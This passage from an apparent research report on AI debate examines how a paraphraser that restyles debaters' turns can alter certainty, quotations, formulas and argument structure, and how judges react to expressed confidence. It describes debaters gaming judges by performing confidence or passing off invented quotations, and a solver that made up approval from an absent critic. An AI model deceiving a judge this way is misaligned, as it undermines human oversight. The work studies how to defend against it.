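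The house style could also prescribe a few standard phrases, such as "it is possible that" and "it is likely that", and the paraphraser would assign one to each claim. Two debaters who expressed the same doubt in different words would then sound the same. The paraphraser could still choose the wrong phrase, and a short list would erase finer distinctions.

A third approach is to state the debater's uncertainty separately from the prose. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how one AI component can make an uncertain decision and pass it on in a form that looks reliable, which they call "confidence laundering". Every model they tested became less overconfident when it also received a signal of how uncertain the earlier decision was. In a debate, the debater could attach a percentage to each main claim, and the software could keep it unchanged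 like any other number. Shi and colleagues warn that a single number cannot convey why something is uncertain, so the judge would still need the debater's reasons.

Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that changes the certainty, but they have not tested this.

### Two opposing turns

Debaters in training are unlikely to write like scientists or radiologists, whose professions teach them to hedge. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiments tended to write emphatically, so a paraphraser might lower their expressed certainty more often than it raised it. Belem and colleagues did not test legal or argumentative writing, and their texts had no opponent who could exploit a changed word. They also did not measure whether the changes affected anyone's decisions. Their results show that a paraphraser can easily alter expressed certainty, but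 how often it does so, and in which direction, could be quite different in a debate.

The effect on a debate would also depend on how much each side hedges. Take these two invented turns about the bridge:

> **Truck side:** The truck may have been over the bridge's weight limit. The driver could have braked in the middle of the span, and that possibly overloaded the north hanger.

> **Corrosion side:** The north hanger had lost 40 percent of its steel. It broke at its thinnest point.

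Now suppose that the paraphraser makes every claim fully certain:

> **Truck side:** The truck was over the bridge's weight limit. The driver braked in the middle of the span, which overloaded the north hanger.

> **Corrosion side:** The north hanger had lost 40 percent of its steel, and it broke at its thinnest point.

The paraphraser applied the same rule to both sides, but only the truck side gained, because the corrosion side had no hedges to remove. Suppose the judge gives each hedged claim a 50% chance of being true and each unhedged claim a 95% chance, and treats the claims as independent. The chance that all three of the truck side's claims are true then rises from $0.5^3$, or about 13%, in the original to $0.95^3$, or about 86%, in the rewrite. The chance that both of the corrosion side's claims are true stays at about 90%, so its clear lead almost disappears.

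The corrosion side can repair some of this if it reads the rewrite and has a turn left. It can ask how anyone knows that the driver braked, and the truck side will have no answer. That may be unfair to the truck side, which never said that the driver did brake, because the judge may now mistake its honest guess for an invention. Nobody can reply after the last round. When both sides write at the same time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, neither can challenge the other's final turn, so any certainty the paraphraser adds there will stand.

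Training could make the loss of hedges a bigger problem. If rewriting regularly removes a debater's hedges, the debater can hedge a guess and still have the judge read it as a fact. Anyone who checked the debater's original text would find nothing false in it.

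## Whether a debater's expressed confidence helps the judge

Rewriting that removes hedges makes a debater seem more confident to the judge than it was. Whether this matters depends on how well the debater's confidence predicted its accuracy.

### Strength and assurance

The word "probably" in "a hanger that thin would probably fail" determines how strong the claim is, and so what an opponent must show to refute it. "I am completely certain" instead conveys assurance, meaning how sure the debater sounds. That assurance may reveal what the debater believes, or it may be put on for the judge.

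A designer can usually tell whether a phrase changes the claim or only expresses confidence by deleting it and asking whether the opponent now needs different evidence. If "I am completely certain" is deleted, the opponent still needs the same evidence. "Absolutely undeniable", from the bridge debate, is a borderline case.

The paraphraser has to preserve the strength of each claim in every debate. Whether it should also preserve a debater's confident tone depends on what debaters gain by sounding sure.

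### When sounding sure is evidence

Suppose the judge has weighed the evidence about the bridge and thinks there is a 60% chance that corrosion caused the collapse, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The judge then considers how sure the corrosion side sounds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sounds sure} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{sounds sure} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

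The table uses invented numbers for two arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sounds sure when right | Sounds sure when wrong | Judge's estimate if it sounds sure | Judge's estimate if it sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer assigns the sides and rewards only winning | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Debater also pays for being confidently wrong | 80% | 40% | 75% | 33% |

If debaters are rewarded only for winning, both gain by sounding sure, so the judge learns nothing from their confidence and should stay at 60%. Removing it then loses no information. If confident errors are penalized, the judge should move to 75% or 33%, depending on how confident the debater sounds, and a paraphraser that removed the expressed confidence would leave the estimate at 60%.

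A judge can also give confidence more weight than it deserves. Suppose the developer rewards only winning, but the judge reasons as if errors were also penalized. If both sides sound sure, the judge's two mistakes cancel and the estimate stays at 60%. But if the corrosion side admits to being unsure while the truck side sounds sure, the odds fall to $1.5 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.25$, a probability of 20%. In training, the corrosion side would soon stop admitting doubt.

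Experiments with people also suggest that an opponent limits misplaced confidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with the adviser and 9.9 points with the debate. The judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probabilities) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 for the adviser. The study did not vary how assured the debaters sounded, so the improvement may have come from hearing evidence for both answers.

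### Letting debaters choose their side

When a debater picks its own side, the choice itself is evidence for the judge. If the debater chooses the corrosion side 80% of the time when that side is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, that choice multiplies the judge's odds for corrosion by four and raises the estimate from 60% to 86%. An assured tone could raise it further, but by less than in the table, because the choice and the tone come from the same belief.

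In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues measured a related signal, which was how often a debater's own choice of side was correct. In "open debate", one debater argued for the answer the model gave when asked the question directly. That answer was correct for 88% of questions about a source text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. A judge who thought both answers equally likely could have reached those accuracies just by knowing which debater had chosen its side. The judges did not know which debater had, because the researchers reused debates from an experiment in which the sides were assigned.

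A developer could tell the judge how confident the debater is in a separate line that the paraphraser doesn't change. But the judge might then defer to the debater, when the point of debate is to catch its mistakes. When a single adviser chose its own answer, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led judges to reject more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

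The choice is also weaker evidence if the debater picks whichever side the judge is likely to favour. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models chose which side to defend. They often switched to the side that would suit the judge after reading a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own view, but rarely switched without the description. A debater in training would learn the judge's leanings from the rewards, even if nobody described them.

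### Arguing for what the model believes

That 2025 study mainly tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they believe what they argue. Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military may use for mass destruction. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same.

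The models debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the main comparison, both debaters wrote at the same time and each model argued both sides. All four models had higher Elo ratings, a chess-derived measure of winning strength, when they argued for what they believed.

A paraphraser might remove something useful if the judge was picking up on real conviction. But Carro and colleagues did not measure how assured the arguments sounded, and the judge's own opinions could also explain why debaters won more often when arguing for their beliefs. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would have this advantage even if they wrote the same way for both sides.

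A second test suggests that conviction is not the cause. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also somewhat more aggressive. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

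These results mean that polish is a poor guide for a judge trying to tell whether a debater believes its argument. They also give some support to rewriting arguments in a house style, which would reduce differences in clarity between sincere and insincere arguments but rightly keep the extra evidence in the insincere ones. The questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether a debater's belief in its argument helped the judge reach the truth.

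### What models' uncertainty words mean

Even a debater with a reason to be honest needs words that match its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models used phrases such as "perhaps" consistently across 11 sets of questions. They judged each model by its own standards, without assuming that it uses such phrases as people do.

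They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over every sentence containing a given phrase. If, on average, 80% of the new answers did not contradict a model's "it is likely" sentences, the phrase had an internal confidence of 0.8 for that model and task.

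Within one task, these averages predicted the confidence behind new uses of a phrase with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across tasks, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. "Likely" in a history debate may therefore reflect a different confidence level than "likely" in a mathematics debate. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so a judge would learn little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

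Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A small Qwen model showed no such drop.

A judge can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it picks. This applies to models answering questions without an opponent. A debater rewarded for winning has another reason to choose words that don't match its confidence.

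### How judges react

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether model judges overreact to such words. GPT-4o added phrases like "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The judges had a reference answer for each one. The table shows the share of 844 correct answers written by GPT-4 that the judges accepted.

| Judge | Plain wording | Sure wording | Unsure wording |
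|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Four of the five judges penalised uncertain wording, and none accepted more answers when the wording was confident. Plain assertion generally worked best, so deleting "I am confident that" could make a turn slightly more persuasive. In a comparison more like a debate, judges chose between a correct answer and a wrong one. When the correct answer sounded uncertain and the wrong one sounded confident, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 52.2%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%.

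These judges are now old. GPT-4o added the sure or unsure wording without regard to whether the answer was correct, so the right response was to ignore it. Human judges mostly did, with 87.3% accuracy when the wording was plain or sure and 87.0% when it was unsure. But they also had the reference answers, so they had little reason to rely on tone.

Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on how the judge works. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one candidate answer more assertive and compared three ways of setting up a judge. The probability of a verdict for that answer shifted by at most 2 percentage points with one setup and by 8 to 14 with another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how emotional tone, rather than confidence, affects typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and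 write no text. Jev, which decided some of the consumer complaints in Priest's study, is a model of this type. When the better of two answers had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Language-model judges from 2026 were less biased overall.

People without a reference answer rely on how confident an explanation sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's explanation and asked how likely its answer was to be right. Estimates were highest when the explanation began "I am sure", lower when it began "I am somewhat sure", and lowest when it began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised people's estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

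The researchers then simulated matching these phrases to the model's internal confidence, which they took from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People's estimates became more accurate and separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the model's ordinary explanations. But when people chose an answer themselves, they were right no more often than before. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. A debate judge always has a second answer to consider, so well-matched wording might help more in a debate.

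### A scored probability outside the prose

A developer could ask each debater for the probability that its answer is correct and show the judge this number separately from the rewritten text. To encourage honesty, the developer could penalise the debater by $(p-t)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A debater that believes its answer has probability $q$ of being right minimises its expected penalty by stating $p = q$.

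This breaks down if the number also helps the debater to win. Suppose winning is worth $W$, each increase in $p$ raises the chance of winning at a rate $k$, and the developer multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$. The debater then does best by stating

$$p = q + \frac{Wk}{2\lambda},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If $W = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and an extra 10 points of stated probability adds 2 points to the chance of winning, then $k = 0.2$ and the debater overstates its confidence by 10 points. A heavier penalty reduces the exaggeration. Hiding the number from the judge would remove it, but would also make the number useless for the verdict.

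The developer also needs to know $t$. Nobody knows the answers to the questions for which debate is most useful, so the developer would have to train debaters on questions with known answers and hope that their honesty carries over to the others. Scoring a debater's stated confidence against the judge's verdict instead would reward it for predicting whether it will win rather than whether it is right.

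Models tend to overestimate their chances of winning a debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates between ten models and asked each model after every speech for its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%, but it rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose to 57.1%. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points.

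Just telling models that errors will be penalized doesn't seem to help. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would get one point for a right answer, get nothing for declining and lose points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least $10/11$, or about 91%, confident. The models almost always answered, even with a penalty of 100 points, and their stated confidence barely changed.

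The stated probabilities were still useful. When the researchers used them to decide which questions a model should decline, every model scored better on a very hard exam than when it decided for itself. The penalties existed only in the prompt, and training with real penalties might work better. Until someone tests that in a debate, a debater's stated probabilities are more useful for comparing its answers with each other than as literal chances of being right.

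### Choosing a rule

| Rule for assurance | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Delete it | The judge loses real evidence if debaters choose sides or pay for errors |
| Keep it | Debaters gain by performing confidence, and honest doubt may lose |
| Map it to a fixed scale of words | The scale suggests finer and steadier distinctions than models make |
| State a scored probability outside the prose | Scoring needs known answers, and debaters exaggerate if the number sways the judge |

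When the developer assigns the sides and rewards only winning, deleting expressions of confidence is the best of these rules, because they give the judge little evidence. A fixed scale makes more sense when debaters have a reason to be honest. Liu and Cohan's results support a short scale, perhaps the three steps that Steyvers and colleagues used. The developer would have to check what each step means on each kind of question. The debater should choose the step, because a paraphraser would have to guess it from the prose.

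### Concessions

A debater's admission against its own side needs separate treatment because it is informative even when debaters are rewarded only for winning. In the bridge debate, the corrosion side admitted that an overloaded truck had crossed that morning. Suppose a debater would admit this 30% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. A judge who thought the crossing was 50% likely before the admission should think it 97% likely afterward. The bad rewrite said only that a truck "may have crossed", which removed most of that evidence.

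The house style should therefore keep the admission, its exact scope and the fact that this side made it. A debater who grants that a truck crossed the bridge has not granted that it caused the collapse. The paraphraser must also avoid inventing concessions. For example, it must not turn "Even if the truck was overloaded, the hanger should have held" into "The truck was overloaded, but the hanger should have held", because only the second version admits that the truck was overloaded.

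For the same reason, the paraphraser should keep a debater's doubts about its own evidence, such as "I am not sure the survey measured the north hanger", even under a rule that deletes "I am completely certain". A weak judge may penalize such doubts too heavily, as Llama-3-8B did, but removing them would hide a real weakness in the argument.

Instructions or training may make concessions rare. In 2025, Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede, and in the DeepMind training runs the critic mostly stopped confirming correct solutions. A debater may also concede a harmless point to seem fair. The judge can then trust the conceded point without trusting the rest of the turn more.

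## Whether technical content and the structure of an argument survive

Rewording is more likely to damage a formula than ordinary prose. A debater loses nothing if the paraphraser changes "the hanger failed" to "the hanger broke". But in the programming debate about the tree, the critic's objection depended on the formula $2n-1$. Changing it to $2n+1$ would have made the objection wrong, and changing it to "about twice the number of nodes" would have prevented the judge from testing it with $n=3$.

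Small edits can also change the meaning of code and measurements. Changing `<` to `<=` can change what a program does, and changing "milligrams" to "micrograms" makes a dose a thousand times smaller. Replacing a defined term with a synonym is also unsafe. "Speed" and "velocity" mean the same in everyday English, but in physics only velocity has a direction. Paraphrasing a quotation removes the evidence of what someone wrote.

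Changing how a number is written can cause problems even if its value stays the same. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether models give the same answer when a question says 0.75 L instead of 3/4 L, and cites earlier findings that changing numerals or units can affect how well models handle quantities. A model judge could have the same weakness. The opponent may also refer to "the 3/4 figure", which the judge will not find in the rewrite.

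### The protected-span method

The usual solution is to keep exact content away from the paraphraser. Suppose a debater writes, "The north hanger lost 40 percent of its steel, so its cross-section fell from 12 cm² to 7.2 cm²."

1. Software detects the protected spans. It can find formulas and quotations by the symbols around them, and numbers with their units by their pattern. Defined terms need a list, which the debaters could supply.
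2. It replaces each span with a numbered placeholder and stores the original in a table. The sentence becomes "The north hanger lost QTY1 of its steel, so its cross-section fell from QTY2 to QTY3."
3. The paraphraser rewrites the sentence under instructions to copy every placeholder exactly.
4. The software puts the stored spans back.
5. It compares the spans in the rewrite with those in the original, character by character. If any are missing, altered or new, the paraphraser starts again from the original turn.

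Let $M(a)$ be the collection of protected spans in turn $a$, counting repeats. The last step requires

$$M(P(a)) = M(a).$$

A simpler method leaves numbers and formulas visible to the model doing the rewriting. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to paraphrase mathematics questions, with instructions to copy all numbers and formulas exactly, and reran the prompt if the numbers in the paraphrase did not match the original. A model that can see "40 percent" can more easily write a grammatical sentence around it, but it can also change the number.

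Most evidence on whether placeholders survive comes from privacy software, which hides personal details from an outside model and restores them in its reply. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two small models write summaries and reply letters from documents containing placeholders. In English, the software correctly restored at least 99% of the placeholders across 760 answers. In Russian, it correctly restored only 94.6% of those standing for names, mainly because it gave surnames the wrong grammatical endings. An earlier version failed whenever a model dropped one of the brackets around a placeholder.

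Paraphrasing is harder than summarizing because a paraphraser has to keep every placeholder, while a summary may leave details out. A paraphraser that keeps each placeholder 99% of the time would still lose at least one in 26% of debates with six turns and five placeholders per turn, if failures are independent. That is tolerable because the software can detect a missing placeholder and request another rewrite.

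Guessing what a damaged placeholder stood for is riskier. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system that replaces real names with invented ones, such as "Ashley Wise". If a reply uses only part of the invented name, the system searches for that part. It has to skip names it has already restored, because a search for "Ashley" could otherwise corrupt "Ashley County". The stricter system in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the stored table and passes further checks, and leaves anything else unresolved. The strict rule suits a debate better, since a formula restored in the wrong place could mislead the judge, while an unresolved one only requires another attempt.

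### What an exact match misses

All these invented rewrites would pass the final check, because every protected span is intact.

| Original | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| If $n$ is odd, then $n^2-1$ is divisible by 8. | The number $n^2-1$ is divisible by 8, where $n$ is an integer. | The claim is now false, for example when $n$ is even. |
| The ratio is roughly 1.5. | The ratio is 1.5. | A measurement of 1.47 now seems to refute it. |
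| There were $k$ cracked bolts, and $k/12$ is above the limit. | The value of $k$ is such that $k/12$ is above the limit. | The judge no longer knows what $k$ counts. |
| The north hanger lost 40 percent and the south hanger 12 percent. | The south hanger lost 40 percent and the north hanger 12 percent. | The numbers have changed places. |
| The inspector doubted the contractor's claim that "the hanger is sound". | The inspector noted the contractor's finding that "the hanger is sound". | The inspector now seems to accept the claim. |

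Beskorovainyi's test has the same gap as the fourth row, since it did not check whether each value returned to the right place.

A designer can close some of these gaps by protecting more text. The protected text could include qualifiers attached to a number, such as "roughly" and "at least", and a formula's conditions and variable definitions. It could also include the words that show who wrote a quotation and whether the debater's source agreed with it. But each addition leaves the paraphraser less to rewrite. In a mathematical proof, protecting every condition and definition might leave only the linking prose.

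Rewriting only that prose could still be worthwhile. In the DeepMind training runs, the solver made up approval from a critic that was absent. The made-up approval contained no mathematics, so a paraphraser could have removed it without changing any formulas.

### How often models change exact content

The largest recent count is in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrote 4,000 scientific abstracts and kept an average of 75% to 90% of the numbers in the originals, depending on the version.

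Those averages overstate how much the models kept, because an abstract without any numbers counted as having kept them all, and about a third had none. For abstracts with numbers, the results imply that the models kept about 63% to 86% of them. The same adjustment for capitalised terms, such as names and acronyms, gives about 66% to 85%.

The method partly explains these losses. Each model first compressed the abstract into key points and then expanded them into a new abstract of at most 250 words. The count also included harmless changes of format, such as 0.37 rewritten as 37%. The results are therefore most relevant to a paraphraser that reduces turns to a list of claims or shortens them heavily.

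Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites with the originals. Both noticed missing details, changed notation and undefined abbreviations. One rewrite used "MnSOD" without giving the full name, mitochondrial superoxide dismutase. Another turned a finding about Eurasians into one about "Europeans and East Asians", a change that a check on numbers and formulas would miss.

Restyling a text seems to do much less damage than condensing and rebuilding it. Priest checked consumer complaints that models had rewritten in different personal styles and found that exact dollar amounts differed in only 0.3% of them and years in 1.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 found a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they agreed on a change in only 1.8%. Both had caught at least 98% of the changes Priest planted, so small changes of meaning are evidently much harder to agree on.

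The flagged changes mostly concerned amounts, certainty, who was responsible, and the people or events involved. Protected spans would prevent only some of these. If debate turns changed at the same rates, between 18% and 53% of six-turn debates would contain at least one material change. The neutral rewrites, which are closer to what a debate would use, changed facts less often than the personal styles did.

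Models also change more code than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that models repairing faulty programs sometimes produced repairs that passed every test but added behaviour nobody had requested. Telling the models to preserve the rest of the code reduced these extra edits and produced more correct repairs. A debate paraphraser has no reason to edit code. Tests can show that a restyled program still works, but they are little use for a three-line fragment quoted in an argument. An opponent may also be attacking the exact line that a restyling would change.

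### Verified quotations

Quotations matter most when the judge cannot read the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about a story that the judge had not seen. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quoted from the story. The judge saw the quotations highlighted as genuine, and a side panel listed them in story order.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes an automatic check of AI debaters' quotations. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. The software does not check quotations that the debater leaves unmarked.

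Quotations helped the model judge more than the debaters' own arguments did. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, least accurate when they could only argue, and in between when they did both, as in the normal setup. The researchers explain that debaters defending wrong answers could lie more easily in their own words. This result supports protecting quotations, but it is little evidence for or against rewriting the prose around them, because a neutral style doesn't remove a lie.

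A paraphraser also cannot supply a quotation that the debater failed to use. The researchers found that in 67% of the debates that human judges decided wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

The researchers had told the model judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway, so the researchers revised the judge's prompt to reduce this. A paraphraser could easily make the problem worse. Suppose a debater invents the quotation "I saw the ship leave" and attributes it to the captain. If the rewrite says that the captain saw the ship leave, the software has no quotation to label, and the judge reads the invention as an ordinary statement of fact.

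The software should therefore check quotations before the turn goes to the paraphraser. It can store each quotation and its label as one protected span, then restore the span after paraphrasing. The paraphraser should never write a label, and the software should delete any label that a debater has typed to make a quotation look verified.

Since warnings did not always work, a developer might replace unverified quotations with a short notice that the words are not in the source. An honest debater could lose a quotation to a typing error, so it should be able to correct the quotation before the judge reads the turn.

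Quote verification also needs stricter rules for technical sources than for stories. If software removes all punctuation before comparing, "1.5" and "15" will match. Even a perfect match shows only that the words are in the source. A debater can quote "the hanger is sound" from a sentence that begins "Nobody who examined it believes that". The opponent has to quote the rest to catch this, or the software has to show the judge the whole sentence.

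### Claims, premises and links

An argument also has a structure that a list of protected spans cannot capture. A claim is a statement the debater wants the judge to accept, and a premise is a statement the debater offers as a reason to accept it. A support link connects a premise to the claim it is meant to establish. A rebuttal link connects a statement to something it counts against, such as the opponent's claim.

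Small words often express these links. In the bridge debate, "but" marked the years of heavy trucks as a rebuttal. A rewrite can lose such a link even if it keeps every fact.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, examined how such structure changes when models rewrite arguments. They used student essays, including three successive drafts of one set, and a collection of very short arguments called Microtexts. They asked the models to improve the texts, not to paraphrase them neutrally. The table shows the average changes per text. The figures for merged sentences come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which the study examined most closely.

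| Texts | Merges of original sentences | Change in premises | Change in claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, first draft | 5.51 | −4.88 | +0.06 |
| Essays, second draft | 6.76 | −6.55 | −0.16 |
| Essays, third draft | 7.78 | −8.90 | −0.14 |
| Other student essays | 3.11 | −2.54 | −0.42 |
| Microtexts | 0.47 | −0.11 | +1.13 |

The number of premises fell sharply in all four sets of essays, while the number of claims hardly changed. The essays also became shorter, and their discourse structure became flatter. Huber and Niklaus measured this structure with trees that show how the parts of a text depend on each other, for instance as a reason or a condition, and a flatter tree has fewer levels of dependence. The Microtexts instead grew about 40% longer and gained about one claim each.

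The loss of premises is probably smaller than it looks. The software gave each sentence a single label, so two premises joined into one sentence counted as one. The sets with the most merged sentences also lost the most premises, and Huber and Niklaus suggest that merging explains much of the loss. The labelling method was also only 77% accurate in earlier tests. Huber and Niklaus compared a sample of the Llama rewrites with the originals by hand and found no significant changes of meaning.

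Even so, models rated the rewrites more persuasive and more coherent than the originals in almost every case, and two human reviewers preferred the rewrites 79% of the time on average. If a rewrite can read better while giving fewer separate reasons, a developer cannot tell from how good it seems whether the argument survived.

When an essay cited references, the model sometimes invented more, so a paraphraser's software should treat references as protected spans and reject new ones. The model also left weak reasoning alone. For example, it neither defended nor removed one essay's claim that GPS errors could send self-driving cars down a flight of stairs. An essay writer might want more help, but a paraphraser in a debate should leave weak arguments as they are, because exposing them is the opponent's job.

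These were older and mostly small models, and none had instructions to keep every premise. Their results show what a paraphraser might do if the house style covers only tone and length. A house style for debate should also require the paraphraser to keep each reason with the claim it supports and the steps in their original order.

### An argument that loses its "only if"

Suppose the corrosion side makes this four-step argument:

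> **Corrosion side:** A sound steel hanger always stretches permanently before it breaks. The north hanger broke without stretching permanently, so it was not sound. The truck's weight alone therefore does not explain the collapse.

The house style asks for short, direct sentences, and the paraphraser simplifies the first one:

> **Corrosion side:** A sound steel hanger that stretches permanently will break. The north hanger broke without stretching permanently. It was therefore not sound. The truck's weight alone does not explain the collapse.

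The opponent reads the rewrite and replies:

> **Truck side:** The corrosion side's argument starts from a false claim. Two other hangers on this bridge stretched permanently years ago, and both are sound and still holding.

The reply is a good answer to the rewrite's claim that every stretched hanger breaks. But the corrosion side originally said that a sound hanger does not break without stretching, and the two surviving hangers are no evidence against that.

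The change also breaks the logic. Let $S$ mean that a hanger is sound, $B$ that it broke and $T$ that it stretched permanently. The original premise is

$$S \land B \Rightarrow T.$$

The north hanger broke and did not stretch, so it cannot have been sound. The rewritten premise is

$$S \land T \Rightarrow B,$$

which implies nothing about a hanger that broke without stretching. The judge therefore sees an argument with a false premise and a conclusion that does not follow, although the original had neither fault.

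An exact-match check won't catch an error that leaves every number, formula and quotation unchanged. Comparing the meaning of the two versions might catch it, but Kaliutau (2026) found in *Same Change, Different Meaning* that model judges approved a planted change more often when the prose around it had also been reworded.

Even if the opponent read the original turn and did not make this attack, the judge would still see a broken argument. The corrosion side could explain the mistake if it had a turn left, but the explanation could take up much of the 100-word limit.

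A simple precaution is to require the paraphraser to keep a short list of logical phrases, including "only if", "unless", "not" and "at least". That would probably have preserved the meaning of this argument, because the paraphraser would have had to keep "only if". It could still have put the phrase in the wrong place, as in "A sound hanger stretches permanently only if it breaks". For a sound hanger, that means the same as the bad rewrite. Another option is to let debaters number their steps and state which ones each conclusion relies on. The paraphraser would then have to preserve those references as well as the protected phrases.

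### Drift under repeated rewriting

When debaters restate their claims from the rewritten transcript, the facts they state can change over several rounds, much as the certainty expressed in X-ray findings changed when Belem and colleagues paraphrased them repeatedly.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much of a document's content survives repeated editing by a model. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked for changes that a second instruction could reverse. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merged them back together. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was an error. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50%.

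Document length made a large difference to how much of the original text GPT-5.4 preserved. The table gives preservation scores out of 100. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Document length | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| About 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

A 100-word debate turn is much shorter than either, and a paraphraser does not have to take documents apart and rebuild them, which Laban and colleagues found caused more errors than local changes. Paraphrasing a debate should therefore lose much less.

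The pattern of errors is still worrying. Most documents deteriorated suddenly rather than gradually. Models often returned them almost unchanged and then lost at least 10 points in a single pair of edits, and such failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A wrong premise may be harder to notice than a missing one because it looks like part of the argument. A developer who tested a paraphraser on a few dozen turns could easily miss such rare errors.

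Experiments with longer chains of rewriting also found drift. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly tested repeated translation and found that distortion built up. More restrictive prompts and less random output both reduced it, although less random output had the opposite effect on expressed certainty. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed texts along for 100 rounds, far more than any debate would need. This filtered the content in ways that human readers might not notice or might even prefer.

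Keeping one table of protected spans for all rounds of a debate can prevent some of this drift. If a debater repeats the figure for the lost steel in its third turn, the software can compare it with the figure from the first turn and flag any difference. Conditions are harder to protect this way, because a debater who restates "only if it first stretches permanently" may use different words each time. The safest rule is to show each debater its original turns alongside the rewrites, so that it can restate its argument from what it wrote.

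## Whether the paraphraser pulls arguments toward its own views

Rewriting errors that follow the paraphraser's own opinions would hurt the same side every time a given question came up, so they would not average out. Training would then reward debaters for arguing what the paraphraser already accepts. Even a trusted paraphraser could cause this, because if it usually gives one answer when asked a question directly, that leaning may affect how it words the arguments.

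### Three ways to tilt a debate

Suppose the paraphraser, when asked directly, usually answers that corrosion brought the bridge down. It might word the corrosion side's points more clearly than the truck side's. It might soften claims it doubts, for example by changing "the truck overloaded the hanger" to "the truck may have put extra load on the hanger". Or it might move both sides toward a middle position, so that both turns seem to blame corrosion and the truck together. This would hurt whichever side had the better case, even though it sounds fair.

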